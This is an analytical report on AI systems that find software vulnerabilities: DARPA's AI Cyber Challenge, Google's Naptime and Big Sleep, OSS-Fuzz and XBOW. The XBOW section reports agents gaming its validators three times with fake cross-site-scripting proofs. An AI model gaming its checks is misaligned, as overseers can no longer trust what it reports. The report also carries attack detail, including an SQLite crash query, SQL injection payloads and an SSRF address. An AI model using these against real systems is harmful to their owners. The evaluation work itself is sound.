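| Planted flaws that at least one system patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 25 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 12 |

The systems patched 68% of the 63 planted flaws, or 80% of the 54 they found. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly says in one place that they patched 68% of the flaws they identified.

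The totals also combine the results of seven systems. The best of them, Atlantis, found 43 flaws, so its own rate was noticeably lower than the combined 86%.

DARPA compares the 86% of planted flaws found in the final with the 37% found in the semifinal (22 of 59). The systems and the models certainly improved in the year between them, but the test also changed. The final had different projects, larger budgets, ready-made OSS-Fuzz drivers and many challenges that directed the systems to a small piece of new code. It is unknown how much of the increase came from better systems.

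DARPA announced 18 real flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java, and noted that maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the full competition database, later counted 25 distinct real flaws in 10 projects. Every team found at least one.

The most quoted figure on cost is $152, which Carney defined as the average cost of a successful task, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a grouping. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* presents it as the price of a fix. The figure looks too low even under Carney's broader definition. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but the submissions that Zhang and colleagues list come to only 590 without duplicates, even counting the wrong ones. The average presumably includes duplicates, and there were many. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs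 of a single flaw.

Spending per flaw found is a more useful measure of cost. Excluding Lacrosse, it ranged from about $900 for RoboDuck to $2,700 for FuzzingBrain, and that money also paid for patches. It doesn't cover development, for which each team had another $250,000 in credits, or the developers' salaries. Models accounted for only $82,000 of the $359,000, and computing for the rest.

### What fuzzing could do alone

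BugBuster found 41 flaws, two fewer than Atlantis, while spending about one twenty-seventh as much on language models. This weakens the case for crediting language models with the contest's finds. Perhaps an ordinary fuzzer could have found most of the planted flaws.

Zhang and colleagues tested this after the contest. They took a plain fuzzing component of Atlantis, one that uses no language model, and ran it on every driver program that could reach a planted flaw. Each driver ran on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, with the OSS-Fuzz settings from the final. They did this three times and counted a flaw as findable if any run triggered it.

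| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing alone could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the contest systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone could find three quarters of the flaws in C code. The organisers made some of these easy to find on purpose. According to their notes, they designed the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks to test patching and the removal of duplicates, so they had no reason to make the triggering inputs hard to find.

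Java was very different because the programs often expected highly structured input such as XML, and the sample files that came with OSS-Fuzz were poorer. Several of the planted Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that, while designing Atlantis, the team realised that running the Java fuzzer Jazzer on more processors would not be enough, because the hard flaws needed meaningful inputs that random changes could not produce.

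The experiment also suggests how far the finalists fell short of their potential. Plain fuzzing found 34 flaws in the laboratory. In the contest, only Atlantis and BugBuster found more, RoboDuck found the same number, and the other four found fewer, although all seven systems had fuzzers. The laboratory runs were easier because the researchers already knew which drivers led to a flaw and did not have to handle eight challenges at once. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

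Many of the misses had mundane causes. Wireshark has 47 driver programs that each take up about 21 gigabytes once built, and the total of about a terabyte could fill a system's disks. Another project, shadowsocks, had five separate overflows in one long function, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as a single bug. But the seven finalists mostly missed different flaws. Of the 34 flaws that fuzzing could find, only two were missed by all seven systems.

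### The case for crediting the models

The 22 flaws that only the contest systems found are the best evidence that something other than plain fuzzing mattered. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute these finds largely to language models.

Models were the main thing the teams had added to fuzzing. Every finalist used them to write inputs, while only a few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are especially informative because they looked for bugs mostly with basic fuzzing and models, and each still found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Buttercup and FuzzingBrain also had no collection of sample inputs prepared before the contest, which might otherwise have explained their extra finds.

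One flaw in the download tool curl could be triggered only by a message in which every field includes its own type and length. Others could be reached only through a regular expression, a compression step or a conversion between different encodings of the same character. Like a checksum, such conditions stop random changes to the input, but a model that can read the code can work out how to meet them.

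Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in the challenges based on code changes. A model can read a few hundred new lines, find a fault in them and write an input for it. Fuzzers can also use the location of a change, through an older technique called directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to chosen lines of code. Atlantis and BugBuster both had directed fuzzing, but it did not help them find any flaws in the changes that the systems without it had all missed. This suggests that knowing where to look was not enough.

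This is a good circumstantial case, but other factors could explain part of the gap. The systems had far more computing power than the laboratory fuzzer. The three laboratory runs used 8,906 hours of processor time in total, while Atlantis's developers planned for about 3,000 cores on each six-hour challenge, or roughly 18,000 hours for one set of changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing, a different fuzzer or better sample inputs might have found more. Extra computing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Buttercup spent only a quarter as much on it as Atlantis and still found flaws that the laboratory fuzzer missed.

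BugBuster was one of the six systems that went beyond fuzzing alone, but it hardly used models to find vulnerabilities. It also had directed fuzzing, an additional fuzzer and sample inputs prepared in advance, and nobody has worked out which of these made the difference.

Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in code changes and only seven came from searches of whole projects. When a system is given a few hundred lines to check, spotting a flaw is closer to recognising one than to finding one in a large project, even if the system then has to prove it.

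The seven planted flaws that neither fuzzing nor any finalist found show weaknesses in both the language models and the fuzzers. Two, in curl, needed an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or encoding. The models made mistakes at some step, and a small program that checked each one might have helped. The other five were in the Java library PDFBox and shared a single driver program. One bug there made the program hang so easily that fuzzers kept triggering it and never reached the deeper ones.

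### Unreliable systems and a missing comparison

The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck did well at first, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases, most likely because Wireshark's terabyte of files filled their disks. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

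Hours before the deadline for entries, Team Atlanta discovered that its system, Atlantis, would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The developers had meant this rule to protect the driver programs, but the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects. The team fixed the rule in time, and later found that none of the names in the final would have triggered it.

Strategy also affected the scores. RoboDuck submitted some patches for flaws it had been unable to trigger, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct ones. A strict execution check would have discarded these finds. But the judges accepted only about a third of RoboDuck's patches overall, and the accuracy factor lowered its score by 16.3 points, enough to drop it from second place to third.

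A low score could result from a weak method, a full disk or a bad gamble. The systems' logs contain too little detail to identify the cause, so Zhang and colleagues could not use the scores to compare the designs directly.

The more serious limit is that neither the contest nor the later study tested how well a model with a simple harness could find flaws. All the finalists relied mainly on commercially available models, so either could have given one of these models a command line, a build of each project and a budget, and counted what it found. The results show a gain over fuzzing alone, but without that test they can't establish whether there was also a gain over models alone.

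Zhang and colleagues tested how well Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could patch the 63 flaws when given the triggering input, the sanitizer's report and the stack trace for each. It patched 33 correctly, compared with 31 for a basic patching agent taken from Atlantis. The full contest systems fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could. Human review mattered because 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. A general-purpose agent could therefore repair about half of the flaws once somebody had proved them, but the test did not measure how many it could have found.

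Theori would probably say that RoboDuck could find quite a few flaws without fuzzing. Tyler Nighswander, who led its team, told Infosecurity Magazine that if someone removed the non-AI part of RoboDuck, "it would still function". This is believable because RoboDuck's agents could go from a suspicion to a working proof without any fuzzing. However, he didn't say how many flaws it would find, and Theori did not enter a version without the fuzzers, which sometimes found a crash before the agents did. The remaining system would also be much more than a language model, since the agents would still need the debugger, the source code index, the builds with sanitizers and the check that runs each proof.

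The discovery scores fit Nighswander's claim fairly well. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, an overview based on interviews with the teams, classes RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain as the two AI-first systems and estimates that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's proofs came directly from models. These two systems earned the most discovery points in Java, with 31.6 and 29.7, where fuzzing alone did worst. In C, where fuzzing did well, they earned less than half as many points as Atlantis and BugBuster. The pattern is suggestive, but outages make it harder to interpret. Apache POI contained seven of the 23 Java flaws, and Atlantis failed on all seven. It might well have come first in Java otherwise.

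Researchers have since begun to separate what the models contributed from what the systems around them did. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a platform that runs the finalists' systems on ordinary machines with fixed limits on processors, memory and model spending, so researchers could remove one component at a time and measure the effect. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which describes a successor to the fourth-placed system, uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 as a baseline for finding the final's 40 flaws in C code. Opus 4.5 is newer than any model in the final, so a strong result for it would not show what the models of June 2025 could have found without those systems.

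## Google's Naptime and Big Sleep

In mid-2023, Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, began building a system that gave a single model a few tools. No finalist in DARPA's contest entered a system of this kind. The team called it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their jobs. Glazunov and Brand described it in June 2024, and by that autumn it had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind.

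### What Naptime gave the model

Naptime gives one model four tools, chosen to resemble those of a human researcher. A code browser shows the source of any named function or variable and lists the places that refer to it. A Python interpreter lets the model do exact calculations and build complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program on an input and can stop at a chosen line so the model can inspect the values there. A reporter lets the model announce success or give up. If the model claims success, an ordinary program called the controller checks whether the target crashed.

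Glazunov and Brand based the design on five principles. The model should have room to reason at length, specialised tools, and a way to interact with the program and correct near misses. The system should verify answers automatically and with certainty, and it should make many separate attempts.

CyberSecEval 2, the Meta benchmark on which Google tested Naptime, originally gave models a prompt containing the whole source file of a small C++ program and required them to reply with only an input for it. They could not write out their reasoning or run the program. Meta's researchers found that every model did poorly and concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

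In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo raised the top score on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests from 0.05 to 1.00. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.) On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, where the model has to crash the program, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Part of that second gain came from the unintended shortcut in some of the test programs. The table leaves the shortcut out, and compares the same models with Meta's prompt and with Naptime:

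| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
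| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

In its post, Google advertises a gain of up to 20 times, but that figure compares one try with Meta's prompt to 20 tries in Naptime. With 20 tries each, GPT-4 Turbo's gain on the buffer overflow tests is fivefold. The tools still made a large difference, since a single try in Naptime did far better than 20 with Meta's prompt. The only successes in the repeated runs of Meta's prompt were partial solutions, which a model could reach by happening to produce an input of the right length.

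The tools helped less with memory corruption. On a single try, they improved GPT-4 Turbo's score only a little, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them. The advantage was clearer over repeated tries. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 after both 10 and 20 tries, as one would expect if it could solve some of the problems and never the rest. In Naptime, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.55. The tools seem to have let it solve some problems it otherwise couldn't, though not reliably.

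Two small changes also had large effects. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer to the memory corruption tests, which by itself raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26. Apparently the original test had missed many of the memory errors that the model's inputs caused. They also added a sentence to the buffer overflow prompt telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, which raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 tries in Naptime.

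GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the harness on the buffer overflow tests. Smaller models struggled to look up code, write a script, run the target and report the result without making a mistake, so the harness helped only models capable enough to use it.

Glazunov and Brand warned that poor testing methods could cause evaluators to overlook a breakthrough in model capability. In their own results, for example, GPT-4 Turbo went from nearly failing a test to passing it without any change to the model. But they were cautious about the scores, because every test program contained a bug and took its input in the same simple way, while much of real security research is working out where to look. They thought such tools had to improve substantially before they could matter to researchers' daily work.

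### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

Four months later, the system found a flaw in a real project, SQLite, which the team had chosen partly because Team Atlanta had already found a flaw there. Google Project Zero published an account with excerpts from the model's work, which makes this the best documented of Big Sleep's discoveries.

The team searched SQLite using variant analysis, which starts from a known bug or a recent fix and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. Team members collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might still be in the code.

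The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite handles conditions, such as `WHERE price = 5`, in queries involving virtual tables. A virtual table behaves like an ordinary table, but a piece of code produces its contents. The model guessed that SQLite might mishandle some of these conditions and began reading the functions involved.

The model tried out its idea by adapting a test that the developers had included with the change. The test failed because it needed a module called `tcl`, which this copy of SQLite lacked. The model worked out from the error message that it needed a different virtual table, searched the source for built-in ones and chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. It then wrote queries using this table and ran them in the debugger until SQLite crashed.

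At this point the model had only a vague notion of what was wrong, and the bug that it hit was not quite the one that it had been looking for. Its explanation became much better once it had a crash to study. It identified the cause and reduced the trigger to a single line:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite refers to a table's columns by number, starting from 0. A condition can also apply to the row's own identifier, the `ROWID`, which is not a regular column, so SQLite uses the special value −1 for it. The code for `generate_series` forgot about this special value and treated it as an ordinary column number. In simplified form:

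```c
int aIdx[7];                       /* seven positions, 0 to 6 */
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - 1;   /* for ROWID: -1 - 1 = -2 */
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );      /* absent from release builds */
aIdx[iCol] = i;                    /* writes to position -2 */
```

There is no position −2 in the list, so the program writes to the memory just before the list. In the team's tests, that memory held part of a pointer, which stores the address of other data, and the program used the damaged pointer on the next pass through the loop. A bug that writes to the wrong memory is usually more useful to an attacker than one that only reads it, like the caption bug in the photo viewer.

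The team thought the flaw was probably exploitable but did not publish a working attack. The agent did not observe the damaged pointer because its copy of SQLite included the `assert` line, a developer's check that stops the program if a condition is false, and this check caused the crash. The result therefore reached the second and third milestones, finding an unknown flaw and proving it, but not the fourth.

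Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Google's team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

### Could a fuzzer have found it?

SQLite is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, and the crashing query is only one line long. Existing fuzzing missed the flaw mainly because it never ran the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without `generate_series`, and another fuzzing set-up used an older version of the function without the bug. A third configuration could have reached the bug, but hardly anyone seems to have used that configuration.

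The team then tried to find the flaw by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program the agent had used. They made sure the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 hours of processor time, AFL had not found the flaw. Adding the words to the fuzzer's dictionary did not seem to help much either. AFL apparently needed a sample very close to the crashing query.

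The likely reason is that fuzzers such as AFL keep inputs that reach new code. A condition on `ROWID` runs most of the same lines as a harmless condition on an ordinary column, with a different number in one variable, so the fuzzer has little indication that it is closer to triggering the bug.

AFL's failure to find the flaw in 150 hours is decent evidence that the flaw was hard for AFL, but weak evidence that fuzzing in general couldn't find it. The budget was small; Zhang and colleagues later allowed up to 288 hours for each driver program from DARPA's final. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, as the team admitted, because random changes to a query mostly produce invalid queries that SQLite rejects immediately. A fuzzer that used SQL's grammar would produce far fewer of these. The team itself said that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep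 at finding vulnerabilities.

People helped Gemini 1.5 Pro by picking the project, filtering the changes and building a copy of SQLite with the developers' checks switched on. The model had also learned a lot about SQLite in training, and in some runs it used `generate_series` without looking it up first. It might have done worse on an obscure program of the same size.

### Closer to an evaluation than to a pipeline

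Big Sleep found this flaw using one model, a general set of tools and an automatic check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on reducing false reports, accordingly classifies it as a single-agent system. Atlantis and Buttercup, by contrast, ran fuzzers alongside their models and passed work between many components.

Naptime is much like the tools that later evaluations routinely gave to models. Even the "bare model" in ExploitBench arguably has more tools than Gemini 1.5 Pro had. The team had also used Naptime to run a benchmark before using it on SQLite. Any evaluator with access to Gemini 1.5 Pro and some engineering time could have tried the same experiment.

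The SQLite find is therefore weak evidence that pipelines were ahead of models. If it was ahead of the evaluations of its day, that was because Google gave a model good tools and a real project to search, which most evaluators had not done. The evaluations would then have fallen short in elicitation and test design, and evaluators can correct both without building a fuzzer.

### OSS-Fuzz, where models wrote the drivers

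Another Google team, OSS-Fuzz, was using models in almost the opposite way. In August 2023, it announced that it was using a language model to write more driver programs so that its fuzzers could reach more code. When the team released the framework as open source in January 2024, the model's drivers were reaching new code in 160 projects.

Google (2024) divides the work into five steps: write a driver, fix any compilation errors, run it briefly and correct obvious faults, run it for longer and sort through the crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. At first, the model could do only the first two. By November 2024 it could do the first four, largely because Google had started including each project's function definitions, data types and existing tests in the prompt. The fuzzer still had to find the inputs that caused the crashes.

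By then the new drivers had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and led to 26 new vulnerabilities. The most important was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Google reported it on 16 September 2024, a few weeks before the SQLite flaw, and OpenSSL's developers published a fix on 16 October. The faulty code had probably been there for two decades, and Google thought no existing human-written driver could have exposed it. The Hacker News (2024) describes it as an out-of-bounds write with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10, which is medium.

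In the cJSON library, the model's driver exposed a flaw in a function for which a person had already written a driver. Running every line of a function can miss a flaw that appears only with certain settings or values.

A conventional fuzzer found the OpenSSL flaw using test programs that language models had written, so Google gave the models too much credit when it called the flaw one of the first in critical software "discovered by LLMs". SC Media reports that all 26 finds used code-bison, a Google model for writing code that was already old by late 2024. Nobody would have expected code-bison to do well on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but it only had to write short programs that called functions correctly, because the fuzzer searched for the flaws.

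This makes OSS-Fuzz a clearer example than Big Sleep of a pipeline achieving something that a test of its model would not have predicted. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction. It places model-written drivers at a level where the system carries out steps that a person has specified. It places Big Sleep one level higher, among the first agents to plan and run the whole task on a target that people had prepared.

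### The flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to exploit it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real attack.

This flaw also made SQLite use an invalid position in a list. SQLite numbered the columns in certain queries with a value that could not go above 32,767. If a query had more column references than that, the number wrapped around and SQLite read outside the list. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.50.2, released on 28 June 2025, according to *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2025).

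Big Sleep had a hint this time, but its strength is unknown. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, adds that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code to do this. If Big Sleep knew which program to examine and which two versions to compare, its search was far narrower than a search of all of SQLite.

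Google declined to give SecurityWeek further details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, which also found no public reports of attackers ever exploiting any SQLite flaw. As of April 2026, the US government's assessment in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) listed only a proof of concept for this flaw. The absence of attacks is consistent with Google having stopped them in time, but also with attacks never having been close.

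The flaw's severity is also debatable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) gives scores of 9.8 and 7.2 under two versions of the same rating system. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker would normally need to send complicated queries directly to the database. The find is still important, but Big Sleep's part in it is much harder for outsiders to judge than in the 2024 case.

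### From 20 reports to a daily check on Chrome

The following month, Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* names the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick among the affected projects. Google withheld the details until developers could fix the flaws, which is normal practice.

A spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* said that Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert checked each report before Google sent it. The discoveries were still autonomous, but readers can't tell from the 20 reports how often Big Sleep was wrong, because Google did not say how many reports the experts rejected.

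In 2025, Big Sleep also found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and V8. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) examines one of the V8 flaws, CVE-2025-10892. A compiler inside V8 stored a count in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535, so a program with enough local variables made the count wrap round. Another compiler in V8 had the same weakness, but the input that triggered it was written in a different language, WebAssembly. Park and Yun's agent, AFuzz, discovered this second flaw by starting from the one Big Sleep had reported.

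Big Sleep was originally meant to look for variants of known bugs, so this was a notable miss, although nobody outside Google knows whether it ever looked for that variant. AFuzz used commercially available models. In a test on 100 past bugs, Park and Yun's four-stage arrangement of agents found nine new bugs, and a single agent that divided up the work itself did about as well. Google's simple design may therefore have been nearly as effective as a more elaborate arrangement of agents.

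Google's *Stronger with every update* (30 July 2026) contains the latest published results. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and repairs flaws, now check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 this system stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, before they reached users. These checks are similar to Big Sleep's work on SQLite in 2024, but they are now routine.

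The same post also gives larger numbers, which are not counts of Big Sleep's findings. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. In early 2026, Chrome's security team built a separate harness around Gemini, and the harness found a flaw that was more than 13 years old. The team later added a second agent to criticise findings, a store of past vulnerabilities and support for other companies' models. SecurityWeek attributes the surge in fixes to this harness. But outside researchers were also sending far more reports than before, and Google does not break the total down by source. An earlier SecurityWeek article said that Google had access to Claude Mythos and that it was unclear which model had found the Chrome flaws.

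Google's Chrome team still finds fuzzing especially effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

### What Google has not disclosed

Naptime's design is public, but Park and Yun point out that Big Sleep's is not. The statement that accompanied the 20 reports of August 2025, as quoted in Open Source For You's *Without Human Input, Google’s Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities*, describes the system only as "powered by Gemini". Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Big Sleep's progress since 2024 came from newer models and how much from a better harness, or whether it is still a single agent with a few tools.

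*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, a 2025 paper on an openly published system, objects that this secrecy prevents independent verification. That is true of the method, but the vulnerabilities Big Sleep found are easier to verify. Google keeps a public list of those it has released details about, and anyone can crash the faulty version of SQLite by running the one-line query from 2024.

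Google's posts do not give the number of projects that Big Sleep searched without success, the number of false reports or the cost of finding each flaw. Even the detailed account of the 2024 flaw mentions only "a number of recent commits" and one successful run. Without the number of unsuccessful runs, nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini 1.5 Pro's chance of finding that flaw was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

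## XBOW

XBOW is a company that uses AI to attack web applications. Its system does the work of a penetration tester (or pentester), someone companies pay to break into their systems and report how. Flaws in web applications often don't cause a crash, so XBOW could not rely on sanitizers to check its models' findings.

XBOW has also published scores for many models running inside its system, including GPT-5. OpenAI had reported only modest hacking ability for GPT-5 the week before.

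### A coordinator and many short-lived agents

XBOW's system can test a live website with little more than its address and a login (black-box testing), or with access to the source code as well (white-box testing). Albert Ziegler, the company's head of AI, outlines the design in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (2026). A coordinator runs for the whole test, keeps track of what the system has learned about the site, and divides the work into hundreds of narrow tasks. Each task, such as looking for one kind of flaw in one part of the site, goes to a new agent.

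The agent chooses an action, such as a command or a short Python script. The system checks that the action is safe, runs it and returns the result, and the agent chooses again. After about 80 actions, XBOW usually stops the agent and starts a fresh one, because long-running agents tend to build on their early mistakes.

In *AI for Pentesting* (2026), Ziegler says XBOW doesn't count a part of a site as covered until at least four agents have examined it. The same model can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

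### How the validators work

The agent that reports a flaw must supply evidence for a separate validator to check, and never confirms the flaw itself. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, gave several examples in his 2025 talk.

One concerns SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor slip commands into a site's database queries. Suppose a shop's product page has an address ending in `item?id=7`, and the site pastes whatever follows `id=` straight into a query. The validator asks the agent for two requests that make the database pause, one for a second and the other for five seconds:

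```
item?id=7 AND SLEEP(1)
item?id=7 AND SLEEP(5)
```

The validator sends both requests itself and times the replies. If the second takes about four seconds longer, the database has probably run the visitor's command. A slow site would delay both replies. The agent can adapt the requests to the site, for instance by encoding the text if the site expects encoded input, while the validator only has to time the replies.

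If XBOW controls the target, it can use a stronger check. It plants a long random string somewhere that no visitor should be able to reach, such as a file outside the website's own folder. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly broken in, because it could not have guessed it. One of these markers exposed CVE-2025-27888 in Apache Druid, a database system. Druid built an internal web address by joining pieces of text, and the agent sent this request:

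```
http://druid/proxy/coordinator@internal-web/flag.txt
```

In a web address, the text before an `@` is a user name, and the server's name comes after the `@`. Druid therefore fetched the marker from `internal-web`, a private server that XBOW had set up for the test. The fetch proved the flaw existed and was itself a small working attack. With web flaws of this type, the third and fourth milestones, proof and exploitation, are often reached at the same time.

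A stricter validator raises fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws. To confirm that an agent can read files on a server, XBOW could ask for a request that returns `/etc/passwd`, a standard file that lists user accounts. An agent can easily supply such a request, but Dolan-Gavitt also showed an agent that made a quoting mistake and read `/etc/passwd` on its own machine instead. XBOW could instead require a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. An agent is much less likely to pass this check by accident, but the check would reject a real flaw that exposed only certain files.

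In Dolan-Gavitt's account, models cheated a validator three times, each involving cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. The validator opened an address supplied by the agent and waited for a pop-up message. One agent supplied `javascript:alert("XSS")`, an address whose own code creates a pop-up without involving the site. In another case, XBOW had switched off the browser rule that keeps different sites apart, and the model was able to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence. Random markers are much harder to cheat, but XBOW can't plant them on a website without the owner's cooperation.

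These checks let XBOW search on a large scale. It selected realistic web applications from about 25 million entries on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It then planted markers in the applications and attacked each one 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. The agents had the source code, which they did not have for most live sites. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more issues. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

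### The comparison with professional testers

In August 2024, a year before that talk, XBOW compared its system with five professional pentesters. According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the company had several pentesting firms write 104 new tasks, so that no model could have learned their solutions in training. Each task was a small web application with a hidden piece of text, or "flag", that a solver could obtain only by exploiting a flaw. *Mako* (2026), which describes another system tested on these tasks, classes 45 as easy, 51 as medium and eight as hard.

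The pentesters ranged from junior to principal level and had 40 hours. The principal, Federico Muttis, had more than 20 years of experience.

| | Tasks solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 85% | 28 minutes |
| Principal pentester | 85% | 40 hours |
| Staff pentester | 59% | 40 hours |
| All five pentesters combined | 87.5% | 40 hours each |

XBOW did better than every pentester on the easy and medium tasks, and came second to Muttis on the hard ones. Their times are hard to compare because a person works through tasks one after another, while XBOW could presumably attack many at once, and de Moor did not report how much computing it used. The tasks also left out much of a pentester's job, such as deciding which of a company's systems to examine.

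De Moor did not name the model or report how it scored without XBOW's system. XBOW later released the tasks, and other researchers have run newer models on them. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports results for Codex, a general coding agent with no special security tools, using GPT-5, which was released a year after XBOW's result. It solved 70 of the 104 tasks in each of two passes, and 81 different tasks across the two. XBOW had solved 85%, or about 88 tasks, with a model from 2024 or earlier.

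This is good evidence that XBOW's system added a lot in 2024, but it doesn't show how much. Dhakal and colleagues limited Codex to $0.75 per task, while XBOW's spending and number of attempts are unknown. Their result also shows that a plain harness with a newer model can score close to a multi-agent system. MAPTA, which has separate agents for planning, attacking and validating, solved 80 tasks with GPT-5, according to *AWE* (2026). Codex solved ten fewer in a single pass and one more in two passes combined.

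### First place on HackerOne

XBOW then turned to real targets on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. In June 2025, it reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 reports at that time, though the listed outcomes add up to only 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
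| Triaged (acknowledged but not resolved) | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports, about 41% of those submitted, and resolved 130, about 12%. These figures contradict the statement in XBOW's post that the organisations had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The other reports weren't all wrong, though, because a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and XBOW attributes many of the "informative" results to programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw.

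XBOW's severity breakdown for the 90 days before the post lists 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low reports, so a third were high or critical. The total of 885 is more than twice the number of reports that organisations had accepted by then, so many of these reports must have been still waiting or turned down. It is unknown how many of the 54 critical reports were accepted. XBOW also describes finding a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 hosts, in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for remote access to company networks.

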